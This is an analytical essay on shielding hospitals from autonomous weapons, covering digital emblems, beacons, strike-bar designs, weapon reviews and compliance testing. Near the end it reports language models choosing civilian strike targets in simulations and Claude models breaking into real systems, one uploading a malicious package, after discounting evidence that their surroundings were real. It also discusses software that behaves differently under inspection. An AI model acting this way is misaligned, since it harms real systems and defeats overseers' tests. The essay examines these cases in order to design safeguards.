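| Unsigned | Someone claims protection but offers no proof |
| Invalid | A signature, date or restriction is wrong |
| Signed | The holder of some key issued the emblem |
| Organisational | A named organisation with a publicly logged key issued it |
| Endorsed | At least one other organisation vouches for the issuer |

Each of the last three can be "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether the unit already trusts one of the keys involved, making eight results in all. Under Linker's specification, every result except "invalid" counts as marking the server, so even an unsigned emblem can mark it. This matches the law, under which a hospital's protection does not depend on paperwork. But Linker strongly recommends against accepting a signed emblem with an untrusted key until the unit has confirmed the key in some other way. These simple emblems are meant for emergencies, when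 a hospital can pass on a key but has no time to set up the rest.

Linker gives no firm rule for choosing which keys to trust, and offers the example of soldiers who rely on the keys of their own state and its allies. That approach is weakest when soldiers are about to attack a hospital, which is when the emblem is most needed, because the hospital's endorsement will usually come from the enemy. An emblem can have several endorsements, and soldiers would probably trust a second one from a neutral state or an aid organisation that works on both sides more than they trust the enemy's.

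### What the cryptography proves

The original paper, *ADEM* (2023), sets three security requirements. The checker must can tell a real emblem from a forgery (authentication), people who mark things they should not must be identifiable (accountability), and checking must not reveal that an attack may be coming (covert inspection). Signatures and public logs largely meet the first two requirements, as long as the people running the hospital's computers are honest.

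*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how dishonest emblem holders could give a military computer the internet address that the emblem covers. They could also route military traffic through a hospital server that carries the emblem, so that an outsider sees only that server. In both cases, every signature would still be valid. David Basin of ETH Zurich, who helped to develop ADEM, also worked on this critique.

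Their alternative puts the emblem inside a sealed area of the processor that even the computer's owner cannot tamper with. For each secure connection, the processor produces a new proof that the program making the connection is running on the protected machine. This took 144 milliseconds per connection in their prototype. They used Tamarin, a program that checks proofs about security protocols, to prove that an owner cannot make an unmarked computer pass as a marked one. The proof assumes that nobody can extract the secret key from the sealed area, but researchers have repeatedly done this with real processors.

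To check a computer's emblem, an attacker must first break into the computer secretly and run a program there, because an outsider cannot reliably tell which machine is answering. A military hacker may be willing to do this, but many hospitals would not welcome an emblem that others can check only after breaking in.

A physical beacon has an advantage over ADEM here because a weapon can measure where a radio signal comes from, and an ammunition store cannot use the hospital's location the way a computer can use its network address. However, the proof covers neither beacons nor ADEM, and no proof about signatures would show that a building with a valid emblem contains only patients.

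### What the internet engineers require

The ICRC has taken the digital emblem to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. In July 2026, Fainchtein and colleagues published the latest draft of its requirements. Protective emblems under the law of war need four properties:

- **Authenticity.** The checker can confirm that the emblem is genuine and that its issuer created it for this particular thing.
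- **Undetectable checking.** Nobody on the other side learns that a check has taken place.
- **Decentralised authorisation.** States and other competent parties authorise emblems, with no central body in charge.
- **Removability.** The issuer can take the emblem down so that nobody can later tell it was ever there.

Two of the requirements serve the attacker. Soldiers will look for emblems only if the enemy cannot fake protection and if looking does not reveal their plans. If a hospital could detect each check, its government could put emblems on all kinds of computers and use them to detect intruders. The painted cross has never had this problem, since a pilot can look at a roof without anyone knowing.

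An emblem may attract attackers, so its issuer must be able to weigh the risk and remove it, as a hospital can paint over a cross. Letting the emblem expire is not enough, because an expired emblem still identifies the building or server as a hospital's. Signed emblems are hard to remove completely, because anyone who saved a copy can prove years later that the hospital signed it. The draft therefore requires designers to specify who might still learn about a removed emblem, and under what conditions. A system like Whiteflag, which writes messages to a permanent ledger, would struggle to make emblems removable at all.

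The beacon scheme does not meet the requirement that weapons be able to check for protection without being detected. When a weapon queries the database, whoever runs it learns which hospital the weapon is near, and when the weapon queries the tag, the tag's owner learns that it is a few hundred metres away. Hinck and colleagues count this partly as a benefit, because a warning of up to 30 seconds might let people leave the building. But no army will fit its weapons with a device that reveals their approach to the enemy's air defences.

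A broadcast-only beacon would let a weapon identify a protected hospital without transmitting anything itself. The hospital would broadcast a signed position and date. The weapon would check the signature with keys loaded before launch, measure the direction of the signal and turn away. It would not need a database link or a tag reader. The beacon would lack the tag's protection against spoofing, though measuring the signal's direction would partly replace it.

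### Proving that an attacker saw the emblem

After an attack on a marked hospital, its staff will want to show that the attacker knew what it was. The requirements draft distinguishes three levels of proof:

| Level | What it proves | Who could hold the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The emblem was there at the time, and anyone could have found and checked it | The hospital or an independent observer |
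| 2 | The attacker also retrieved it | The attacker; the hospital only if checking is detectable |
| 3 | The attacker also validated it | Only the attacker |

A record proving that a military unit retrieved a hospital's emblem could also give warning of an attack. If the hospital's server logs the retrieval at two in the morning, the log is good evidence after an attack at four, but the staff could also read it at five past two and warn their army. Fainchtein and colleagues therefore treat the second and third levels as incompatible with undetectable checking, except where the attacker alone keeps the record.

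Hiding the log until after the attack does not solve the problem, because someone on the hospital's side would have to hold it in the meantime, and the attacker would have to trust that person not to read it. The attacker's own weapon could instead store the log in a form its operators cannot alter, but investigators would then depend on the accused army to hand it over.

The first level is more useful than it seems, because an army that attacks a hospital has a duty to check what it is attacking. If a valid emblem was within easy reach and checking for it was easy and safe, the army has a poor defence for not having looked. With a beacon, an independent receiver a few streets away could record, without the attacker's help, that a valid emblem was available, but it could not show that the signal had reached the weapon through the jamming.

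### Why the digital emblem does not yet mark a building

The IETF group has limited its first version to things with a domain name. According to its charter, *Digital Emblems (diem)*, the group will first develop a way to find and validate emblems through the domain name system, and it has excluded methods that work at close range, such as QR codes and Bluetooth. An approaching drone's sensors can detect the outside of a building or an ambulance but not a domain name, so the drone has nothing to look up.

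The engineers also considered physical objects. An earlier IETF draft, *Digital Emblems* (2024), recommended that emblems also be readable optically or by short-range radio. But the many proposed uses, which ranged from diplomatic bags to chemical shipments, had conflicting requirements, and *Digital Emblems Part Deux*, a summary of the discussions, records that participants could not agree on the scope. Starting with domain names was a sensible way to get something finished, but it may be too narrow even for computers. A participant objected in October 2025 that many devices have only a numerical address (*Minutes interim-2025-diem-01*).

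In January 2026, *Digital Emblems* (Deccio, Fainchtein and colleagues, 2026) still limited emblems to marking digital things, but by July the definition included physical places and things. The July draft also describes an emblem for protected wetlands that would let anyone check whether a given location is inside one, and an emblem for civil aircraft that would carry the flight plan and current position. With small changes, the wetland emblem would suit a protected zone and the aircraft emblem would suit an aid convoy. Fainchtein and colleagues also insist that the general design must not assume internet access, which a weapon under jamming will not have.

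But these are possibilities for later work. In July 2026, an army that wanted its drones to recognise a digital emblem on a hospital roof had no standard to build to. The charter requires the group to finish the requirements, then the architecture, then the protocol, and it was still working on the requirements, the only text it had formally adopted. Linker's specification of ADEM was an individual proposal, and *Digital Emblems* (Rosenberg, 2026) sketched how the parts might fit together without proposing a particular architecture.

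### The project's status and legal standing

On 9 July 2026, the ICRC launched the second phase of the project at CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, and presented a prototype it had developed with ETH Zurich. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, several national Red Cross societies have tested the prototype, but testing and refining it will take several more years. Nobody yet knows what it will cost. Stéphane Duguin, who heads a Geneva foundation that helps aid organisations with cyberattacks, called it a good solution but warned that some organisations may lack the money or skills to use it.

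Political support is broad but not binding. In October 2024, the states party to the Geneva Conventions and the Red Cross and Red Crescent societies adopted a resolution encouraging the ICRC to continue its consultations. A coalition of large technology companies has also pledged support. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* states that the emblem creates no new legal protection and does not replace cybersecurity.

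No treaty defines the digital emblem yet. Attacking a hospital's computers is already illegal, so the emblem would not change what armies may do. A treaty definition would mainly affect how the law treats misuse of the emblem. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that once the digital emblem is part of the law, the rules on the red cross would apply to it fully, including every state's duty to stop people from using it to shield military systems.

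States could amend Annex I, which already specifies the blue light and the radio signals, or negotiate a fourth additional protocol, which would take longer. Amending the annex is the obvious choice for a technical standard, and the same amendment could later cover a beacon for buildings. But the annex belongs to Additional Protocol I, which the United States and Israel have not joined, so the amendment would not bind them. Both could still instruct their forces to respect the new signals.

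### Whether an emblem can do more than inform

The usual objection to the digital emblem is that an attacker can read it and attack anyway, and its developers agree. Fainchtein and colleagues write that an emblem "exists to inform" and may even make an attack more likely. D'Cunha and Vignati compare it to a lighthouse, which shines but does not fire cannons to call attention to itself. Gisel responds that when the red cross was introduced in 1864, some people feared that marked ambulances would become targets, but the opposite happened. That precedent is somewhat reassuring, but recent data on aid workers are closer to present conditions, and they show no consistent effect from visible marking.

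Engineers can program an autonomous weapon to abandon a strike whenever it validates an emblem. The emblem could then stop the attack without anyone having to be persuaded, instead of only informing the attacker. But, like a geofence, the emblem would work only as long as the army that owns the weapon wanted it to.

An army that installed this feature would soon encounter vehicles misusing the emblem and come under pressure to switch it off. Whether it should do so depends on how common misuse is. If three of every 100 vehicles with valid emblems were ammunition trucks carrying stolen beacons, obeying the emblem would let three trucks through and spare 97 ambulances. Switching the feature off to attack the trucks would expose the ambulances to every error in the weapon's target recognition. The army would do better to leave the feature on, report the stolen beacons to whoever authorised them,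 and send a crewed aircraft or a piloted drone to check any suspicious vehicle.

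## Deciding what the weapon does when protection is in doubt

Even if an army's weapons avoid every listed or marked hospital, the army still has to decide what the weapons should do when enemy soldiers start firing from one.

### How a hospital loses its protection

A hospital has two layers of protection. As a medical unit it has special protection, which forbids armies to attack it or interfere with its work. As a civilian object it also has the general protection that covers houses and shops. Jourdan (2026), in *When loss of protection does not permit attack*, stresses that the hospital must lose both before anyone may attack it. The attacker has to go through five steps:

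1. Establish that someone is using the hospital, outside its medical work, for acts harmful to the enemy, such as firing from it, storing ammunition or sheltering unwounded fighters.
2. Give a warning, with a reasonable deadline where appropriate, and find that the acts continue.
3. Establish that the part in use makes an effective contribution to military action, and that destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at that moment.
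4. Judge that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with that advantage (proportionality).
5. Take all feasible precautions to reduce the harm.

Treating wounded soldiers, posting guards with light weapons and keeping rifles taken from patients are not harmful acts. Even a harmful act may not justify an attack. Jourdan imagines a remote medical post where an armed group has hidden a cache of obsolete radios. Soldiers may search the post and seize the radios, but bombing it would bring no military advantage.

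The warning required before attacking a hospital is the step a fast weapon is most likely to skip. Rao and Breitegger (2025), in *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals*, write that military necessity never excuses an attacker from giving this warning, even though the attacker loses the element of surprise. Gillard (2026), in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, also reads the treaties as requiring a warning in every case, but reports that some military manuals drop the requirement for troops under fire from a hospital. A very short deadline would settle much of the disagreement, since the treaties require only that the deadline be reasonable. In practice, armies seldom give a warning. Gillard found no report of one before attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen or Myanmar.

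Warnings can work when the side giving them specifies what is happening and where. In Yemen, one side told a medical organisation that fighters had gathered near its facility, and the managers persuaded the fighters to leave. A warning also lets a hospital correct the enemy's mistake. Gillard points out that after a battle, an enemy tracking signals can mistake the phones of many wounded fighters in one building for a military communications unit.

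It also matters where the fighters are. Jourdan argues that if they set up a mortar in the street outside, they break the law by endangering the hospital, but the hospital keeps its special protection because they haven't used the hospital itself. The mortar is still a lawful target, subject to proportionality.

### Which steps need a person

| Step | What software could do | What needs a person |
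|---|---|---|
| Harmful act | Trace shells to a firing point and compare it with the hospital's boundary | Judge whether the act falls outside the hospital's medical work |
| Warning | Send a message on every channel and time the deadline | Decide whom to warn, what to reveal and how long to allow, and consider the reply |
| Military objective | Report whether the mortar is still there | Judge what destroying it would achieve now |
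| Proportionality | Estimate how many people are within reach of the warhead | Weigh the harm to them and to medical care against the advantage |
| Precautions | Find the aim point that endangers fewest people; break off | Consider waiting, searching the building or using another weapon |

Better sensors would improve the middle column, but the right-hand column would still be needed. Proportionality, for example, depends on what other medical care is available. Gillard notes that damage to a hospital that was proportionate early in a war may no longer be so once other hospitals have closed. A weapon activated in the morning cannot account for the closure of the city's only other hospital at noon unless someone sends it that information and its designers have made it able to use it.

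Software can break off a strike without determining whether it would have been lawful, because an army may always choose not to attack.

### Three designs

With an absolute bar, the software blocks every strike that would affect a protected site, and nobody can lift the block during the mission. With a liftable bar, a named person can lift it for one strike. Instead of a bar, a weighing design sets signs of protection against signs of a target, and the weapon strikes if the total passes a threshold.

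| Situation | Absolute bar | Liftable bar | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, camera and beacon disagree | Any one sign of protection blocks the strike | The same, but the weapon refers the conflict to the named person | The software combines the signs into a score and may strike |
| Contact lost | The block stays; the weapon gives up once its list is too old | The block stays and any permission lapses | The weapon continues with the evidence it has |
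| Enemy fires from a hospital | No strike by this weapon | A strike is possible after a warning and a human decision | A strike is possible at once |

Weighing the evidence is attractive because a single stolen beacon would not outweigh strong evidence that a truck was carrying ammunition. But ordinary mishaps can together lead to a mistaken strike. Suppose the odds are 50 to 1 that a listed building is still a working hospital. The beacon is silent, which is five times as likely if soldiers have taken the building over, so the odds fall to 10 to 1. The camera detects no red cross, which is three times as likely after a takeover, and detects a military vehicle, which is ten times as likely. The odds are now 1 to 3, which means a 75 percent chance that soldiers have taken over, so software that required 70 percent confidence would allow the strike.

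These ratios are invented, but the weakness does not depend on them. One shell landing nearby could have cut the beacon's power, covered the cross with dust and brought in an ambulance that the software misclassified as an army lorry. The calculation would then count one event as three independent pieces of evidence.

Weighing also fits the law badly. A hospital keeps its full special protection until its users have ignored a warning, and no amount of sensor evidence can replace that warning. Commanders do weigh harm to a hospital when they attack something next to it, but that is a different decision from attacking the hospital itself. According to the ICRC commentary that Jourdan cites, an attacker who doubts whether conduct is harmful to the enemy should treat it as harmless. A weapon that holds its fire at any sign of protection comes closest to that rule, but it is also the easiest to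 stop with a forged signal.

### Who may lift the bar

Gillard suggests that armies may need to require higher-level authorisation for attacks likely to damage medical facilities, but does not specify a rank. The officer who requested the strike should not be the one who authorises it, because an officer whose soldiers are under fire has a strong reason to approve. The authorisation should include the aim point, the weapon, the reason, and when and to whom the army gave its warning, and it should expire within minutes. The software could reject an authorisation with any of these entries missing. An officer could still claim a warning that was never given, but the false claim would be on record.

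Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that human oversight of military AI is often a formality, because incentives and excessive trust in the machine undermine it. An officer who receives ten requests an hour will probably start approving them by habit. A bar that an officer can lift therefore works only if requests are rare and officers are not penalized for refusing them.

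If the weapon loses contact and its request for permission goes unanswered, the software must treat the silence as a refusal, however long it lasts. If an officer has already given permission, that permission should lapse when the link fails, because the officer can no longer withdraw it if nurses wheel patients into the courtyard. An enemy with a jammer could exploit this rule to protect a mortar, but the army could still attack the mortar by other means.

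A strike is no longer autonomous under the ICRC's definition once a person has chosen the target. A liftable bar is therefore an absolute bar on autonomous strikes, plus an option for people to use the same munition themselves. An army with piloted weapons nearby loses little by choosing the absolute bar, which is also simpler to build and has no override for a hurried commander to misuse. The liftable bar makes sense for weapons with a dependable link and no piloted alternative. Weighing should be used only to add reasons to hold fire.

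### The case for minimally-just AI

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018), two Australian researchers propose "minimally-just AI", or MinAI, a safeguard that can only prevent attacks. They point out that ordinary weapons already hit Red Cross buildings, and that a guided bomb struck a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. They ask why a missile seeker that can recognise its target should not also recognise a red cross and abort.

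In Galliott and Scholz's design, people choose the target in the usual way. The weapon overrides the order only if it detects an unexpected protected object or behaviour in the target area, such as an emblem, a protected site or a sign of surrender. By contrast, they call Arkin's ethical governor "maximally-just" because it also works out which attacks are permissible. Mistakes in that reasoning could kill people. Galliott and Scholz consider the limited safeguard a moral duty and the more ambitious one optional, perhaps unethical. They want the limited version to become a recommended standard in weapon reviews, with emblem images and code open to every country.

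Under this design, if the software detects a red cross that isn't there, the army forgoes a strike, but if the software overlooks a real one, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the safeguard. Even a poor detector can therefore reduce mistaken attacks, provided commanders do not become less careful because they have it.

MinAI responds only to unexpected emblems. If targeting staff already know about an emblem and have decided to attack anyway, the weapon does not respond to it. This lets an army attack a misused hospital, but it also lets staff disable the safeguard by recording an emblem as expected. With an autonomous weapon, nobody has chosen a particular target, so nobody has examined the emblem beside it. The software should therefore treat every emblem as unexpected, which makes MinAI an absolute bar on attacking wherever the weapon detects one.

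### Objections and replies

If weapons turn away from red crosses, fighters have more reason to paint them on their ammunition stores. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, a war crime, and that armies could check suspicious emblems with the Red Cross. But Gillard describes perfidy as feigning protection to kill or injure an enemy or, in wars between states, to capture one. Painting a cross on an ammunition store merely to keep it from being bombed may therefore not be perfidy, though it is still an unlawful misuse of the emblem. Using a real hospital to shield military equipment is also unlawful.

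Galliott and Scholz recognise that the law will not deter every fighter who is afraid of a drone from misusing an emblem. But the safeguard stops only a machine from attacking. People can investigate the store and, if it is not a medical facility, attack it under the ordinary rules. Fighters who shelter behind an emblem gain time, which may be valuable to them, but not immunity. The attacker still has duties towards the patients even when fighters abuse the emblem.

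Withholding a strike can also lead to deaths, for example if the mortar it would have destroyed goes on to shell a market. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) makes the general point that restraint can be "ethically costly" when leaders accept avoidable harm to keep their own hands clean. MinAI's supporters cannot dismiss this objection by saying that a false recognition "only" prevents a strike.

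How much it matters depends on the numbers. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 ordered strikes would hit a protected site by mistake. If the safeguard recognises six of the ten and wrongly stops 2 percent of the other 990, it prevents six mistaken strikes and about 20 lawful ones. If each mistaken strike would have killed ten people, it saves 60 lives. The 20 missed strikes would have to cost an average of three lives each to cancel that benefit. Some might, but many lawful targets would still be there ten minutes later, after a person had looked at the picture. (The figures are invented, and a detector with more false alarms could easily do more harm than good.)

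The remaining objection is political. An army could advertise that its weapons will not strike anything marked with a red cross, and so win acceptance for autonomous weapons that still cannot recognise a farmer or an unmarked clinic. Galliott and Scholz give some grounds for this worry by presenting MinAI as an answer to the campaign against "killer robots", whose aim they take to be a ban on all AI in weapons. But a treaty could forbid weapons that select their own targets while allowing, or even requiring, software that aborts a strike ordered by a person. MinAI is easiest to defend on the missiles and piloted drones that armies already use.

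### A mortar in the hospital grounds

During the siege of Sarajevo, Bosnian government forces fired mortars from the grounds of Koševo Hospital, and the besieging Bosnian Serb forces shelled the hospital. At the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the judges who tried the Serb commander, Stanislav Galić, found that the shelling was not aimed at any military target. The appeal judges disagreed in part (ICTY, 2006). They held that mortar fire from the grounds made the hospital a legitimate target, but only for as long as the other side reasonably needed to respond, and only for weapons suited to attacking the mortar.

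Some of the Serb attacks met that test. Others did not, because the gunners had used anti-aircraft guns, which armies do not use against mortars, or had fired when there was no mortar fire to answer. The first dated attack on the hospital came two months before the first dated attack from it. The judges also said that attackers must give a warning first, though their discussion of the attacks they accepted does not mention one.

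Suppose that, at 14:00, a mortar in the car park of the hospital near the front line fires six rounds at soldiers two kilometres away. A loitering munition overhead has mortars in its target profile, and its camera has detected this one. The munition's no-strike list includes the hospital, and the hospital's beacon is working.

With the weighing design, the munition might strike by 14:01, before anyone has warned the hospital. If the nearest ward is 30 metres from the mortar and the warhead can injure people 50 metres away, fragments could reach 20 metres into the ward. With an absolute bar, the munition does not strike, so the soldiers have to move, take cover or wait for their commander to deal with the mortar in another way, and some may die in the meantime.

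If the bar can be lifted, the munition refers the target to the named officer. At 14:03 the officer telephones the hospital and radios the enemy command to say that a mortar fired from the north car park at 14:00, and that it must stop firing and leave by 14:13. If the crew drives away, the army may take no military action against the hospital under Rao and Breitegger's rule. It may still attack the mortar on the road, away from the hospital and from civilians. If the hospital replies that the car park is empty, the officer has to check the picture and the location again.

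If the mortar fires again at 14:15, its crew has ignored the warning. The officer must then judge whether striking the mortar, but not the wards, would be proportionate. The munition's warhead is too large to use 30 metres from patients, so the officer should look for a smaller one or wait for the mortar to move. If a munition with a 15-metre radius is available, the officer might permit one strike on that aim point until 14:25, but the permission lapses if the link fails at 14:20.

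The treaties do not specify when a misused hospital regains its special protection. Gillard argues that the hospital should normally lose protection only for as long as the harmful act lasts, though repeated misuse may justify asking for further assurances. The army should therefore leave the hospital on its no-strike list and separately record any permission to attack it. When the permission expires, the hospital is protected again without anyone having to remember to restore its entry.

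## Testing compliance and proving it to the other side

An army can order its engineers to make every weapon hold its fire at any sign that a target is protected, but it still needs evidence that the weapons do, which it can get by testing them. The enemy and the staff of a protected hospital cannot run these tests, so they have to rely on whatever the army is willing to show them.

### What a weapon review covers

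Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers carry out this weapon review before the weapon enters service. For a rifle, they can mostly examine the weapon itself. Whether an army can use an autonomous weapon lawfully also depends on the target profile, the no-strike list and where a commander activates it, so a useful review sets conditions on its use. For example, lawyers might approve a loitering munition only with a no-strike list less than 24 hours old, and only for daytime use where ambulances lack thermal tape.

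A definition that the UN's expert group agreed in September 2026 may widen these reviews. It describes an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new wording could cover any sensor or analysis software that can help select a target, and that states might then have to review all of it under Article 36. Sari finds it unclear whether states intended this.

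The broader reading is better for protected sites. The failures at Kunduz included a broken data link and a no-strike list that never reached the crew, and a review of the gunship's guns would have found neither. Lawyers should examine any component that can send the weapon to the wrong place or keep the no-strike list from reaching it, but they need not examine every weather station.

The United States has not joined the Protocol and reviews autonomous weapons under its own policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. Senior officials must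 approve many weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive that approval when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

The rule on time and area is the closest the directive comes to a geofence, but it sets only an outer limit. A weapon that strikes a clinic inside the intended area has not broken that rule.

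### A pass/fail test for emblems

The Defense Department does not specifically require its targeting software to recognise aid workers or other humanitarian actors, and it has no standard for measuring whether the software does. In April 2026, Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* treated this gap as a failure to take feasible precautions, reasoning that software can already learn to recognise a red cross, so an army that does not test for this has omitted a precaution it could have taken.

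This is convincing for large targeting systems, whose developers have the computers, images and money. It is less convincing for a drone with a small chip and a blurry thermal camera. Such a drone may not be able to recognise an emblem at all, but the army would have to test it to find out.

The article proposes that the Pentagon's director of operational testing add a pass/fail test. Software would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. For an autonomous weapon, the equivalent failure would be carrying out the strike. Before deployment, regional commanders would have to certify that a system had been validated for the aid organisations and civilian conditions in their area, which would help with the many local logos that no general training set includes. The ICRC, possibly with OCHA, would set up a group to agree on training data and standards for every military.

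Software could pass the proposed test by never recommending a strike, so the test also needs pictures of lawful targets without emblems and a limit on how many of these the software may wrongly spare. Otherwise a developer could pass with a setting so cautious that units would change it as soon as they received the system.

The test also needs enough pictures. A detector that misses 5 percent of emblems has a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 pictures without a miss (0.95²⁰). With 100 pictures, the chance falls to 0.6 percent.

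### What a clean result proves

In a much longer test, a detector might examine 3,000 marked vehicles and miss none. If its true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of missing none (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The testers can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A simpler method, dividing three by the number of trials, gives nearly the same answer.

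A rate just below 1 in 1,000 still allows about ten misses in 10,000 encounters. Even a few misses during the test raise the limit considerably:

| Misses in 3,000 trials | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) | Misses this allows in 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 16 |
| 2 | 2.1 in 1,000 | 21 |
| 5 | 3.5 in 1,000 | 35 |

The calculation treats every trial as independent. If the 3,000 trials were 100 video frames from each of 30 flights, and all frames from a flight succeeded or failed together, the army would in effect have run only 30 trials. A clean result would then rule out only miss rates above 9.5 percent.

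The figure also applies only to the conditions of the test. If 2,700 of the trials took place in daylight and 300 at night, the night trials alone rule out only rates above 1 percent. An army that met 5,000 marked vehicles at night could miss 50 of them, five times the maximum that the headline figure implies for all 10,000. A test without smoke, snow or torn flags gives no figure for those conditions. An enemy who discovers a pattern of stickers that hides a red cross from the detector can use it every time, and no number of trials without the stickers would reveal the weakness.

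A rule that allows no misses is demanding for developers too. A good detector that misses 1 emblem in 10,000 would pass a 3,000-trial test only 74 percent of the time. One that misses 1 in 1,000 would pass 5 percent of the time, but would have a 64 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts with new pictures each time. Testers should therefore report every attempt and keep the test pictures from the people who train the detector.

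Retraining changes the detector, so the earlier trials no longer count in full. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts, called for a new review only when a change significantly affects how a weapon identifies and engages targets, or the weapon's expected effects. Someone has to decide which changes are significant, and the developer has an interest in calling them minor. An army that updates its software every week cannot stage 3,000 flights each time, but it can rerun recorded footage overnight and save the flights for larger changes. A separate geofence checker also helps, because its proof and tests remain valid when engineers retrain the detector, as long as nobody changes the checker.

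### AI agents and stated limits

A detector only has to recognise particular things in a picture. Armies now also use large language models to help identify and rank targets, and a future weapon might receive its limits as written instructions, such as an order not to strike inside a zone. Testing whether such a system will comply is harder than testing a detector, because the system's behaviour can depend on the whole situation.

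In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put three language models in charge of forces in 90 simulated crises and counted the civilian objects they chose to strike. All three chose some, with Llama 3.1 averaging about 3.5 per simulation and Gemini 2.5 about 0.9. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. But the nearly fourfold difference between two models on the same kind of task means an army cannot test one model and assume another will behave similarly.

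An AI agent can also break a limit because it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

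The four incidents came to light because they went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. None involved a weapon, but they are still relevant to weapon design. The testers were relying on an isolated network, and once the isolation had failed, the written description of the situation made matters worse by implying that nothing the models did could cause harm. A weapon's limits should therefore be enforced by a separate checker that does not accept the model's account of where it is. Engineers should also test the weapon with false information, such as a leftover setting that marks a real mission as an exercise.

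In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that current tests of language models leave out most of what matters in targeting. Companies test their models in controlled, static settings, which reveals little about how the models would perform in a headquarters where people have seconds to approve a target. They would test the model together with its data, screens, operators and chain of command, at the pace of real operations. They also want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, instead of waiting for evidence of harm.

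The Pentagon has reported that in an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian surroundings by 97 percent. Shoker and Dorsey object that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. The Army could also measure accuracy by planting known errors in the exercise data, such as a school recorded as a barracks, and counting how many the staff catch. The Army now has fewer people to help with this, since the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025.

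### Why software cannot be counted like missiles

Test results do little to reassure an enemy who suspects that the army invented them. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with similar suspicion under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by sending inspectors to count missiles at each other's bases and watch the gates of missile factories. This worked because missiles are large, slow to build and hard to hide.

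Two identical drones can carry different software, one version with a geofence and one without. A technician can copy either version onto a thousand drones overnight, and can restore the geofence before an inspection. Inspectors therefore can't tell from counting the drones which version they will carry the next day.

Armies also want to keep their software secret so that an enemy cannot exploit its limits. On 4 September 2026, before the UN experts adopted their report, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript. Turkey also stressed that the report created no new legal obligations. A state this careful about a non-binding text is unlikely to show its code to an enemy during a war.

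### Giving an enemy some assurance

Without reading the code, inspectors could choose drones at random, load a test zone on an empty range and watch whether they strike targets inside it. If 5 percent of a large fleet lacked the limit, testing 59 drones would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that did. If all the tested drones passed, this would at least show that most of the army's drones can obey a zone, which is far from certain when some have no satellite receiver.

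Software can also behave differently during an inspection. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. A weapon could similarly recognise a test range from its coordinates. And few armies at war would let anyone connected with the enemy near their drones, so inspections are realistic mainly during a ceasefire, with inspectors from a neutral state.

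An army can commit itself to a particular version of its software without revealing the software. A standard program turns the software and the zone file into a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character. The army deposits this fingerprint with a neutral body when the agreement begins. It should add a long random number to the files before calculating the fingerprint, because an enemy could otherwise guess the contents and check the guess against the fingerprint.

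If a weapon hits the hospital two weeks later, the army can show investigators the files, and the fingerprint will prove that they have not changed since the deposit, but not that the weapon carried them. A chip in the weapon could sign a fingerprint of whatever software it loads at launch, but the army controls the supply of chips, and researchers have broken into sealed processors. The deposit is most useful if investigators recover an unexploded drone. If its software matches no version that the army deposited, the army will have to explain why.

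The hospital's staff care more about whether anything hits them than about fingerprints. Watching the zone costs the army no secrets, but how much it proves depends on how dangerous the place was before. If an average of three strikes a month had hit the area, a month without one would have only a 5 percent probability by chance (e⁻³), so it would be good evidence that something had changed. If there had been one strike every two months, the zone would have to stay quiet for six months to provide equally good evidence. (This assumes that strikes occur independently, whereas real ones tend to come in bursts, so a quiet month proves less.)

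A quiet month also does not show whether the army installed a limit on its drones, moved them to another front or ran out of them. The reason matters a great deal to a director deciding whether to keep the hospital open through the next offensive.

Neutral monitors can turn such observations into a record that both sides have some reason to trust. They can put cameras and microphones around the zone, collect fragments and record the time and direction of each strike. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe monitored the front in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, partly with cameras and drones, although the parties often restricted its movements and jamming disrupted its flights. Monitors need the parties' permission to be there. The ICRC often has that permission but usually raises violations with the parties in confidence, so another body would have to produce a public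 record.

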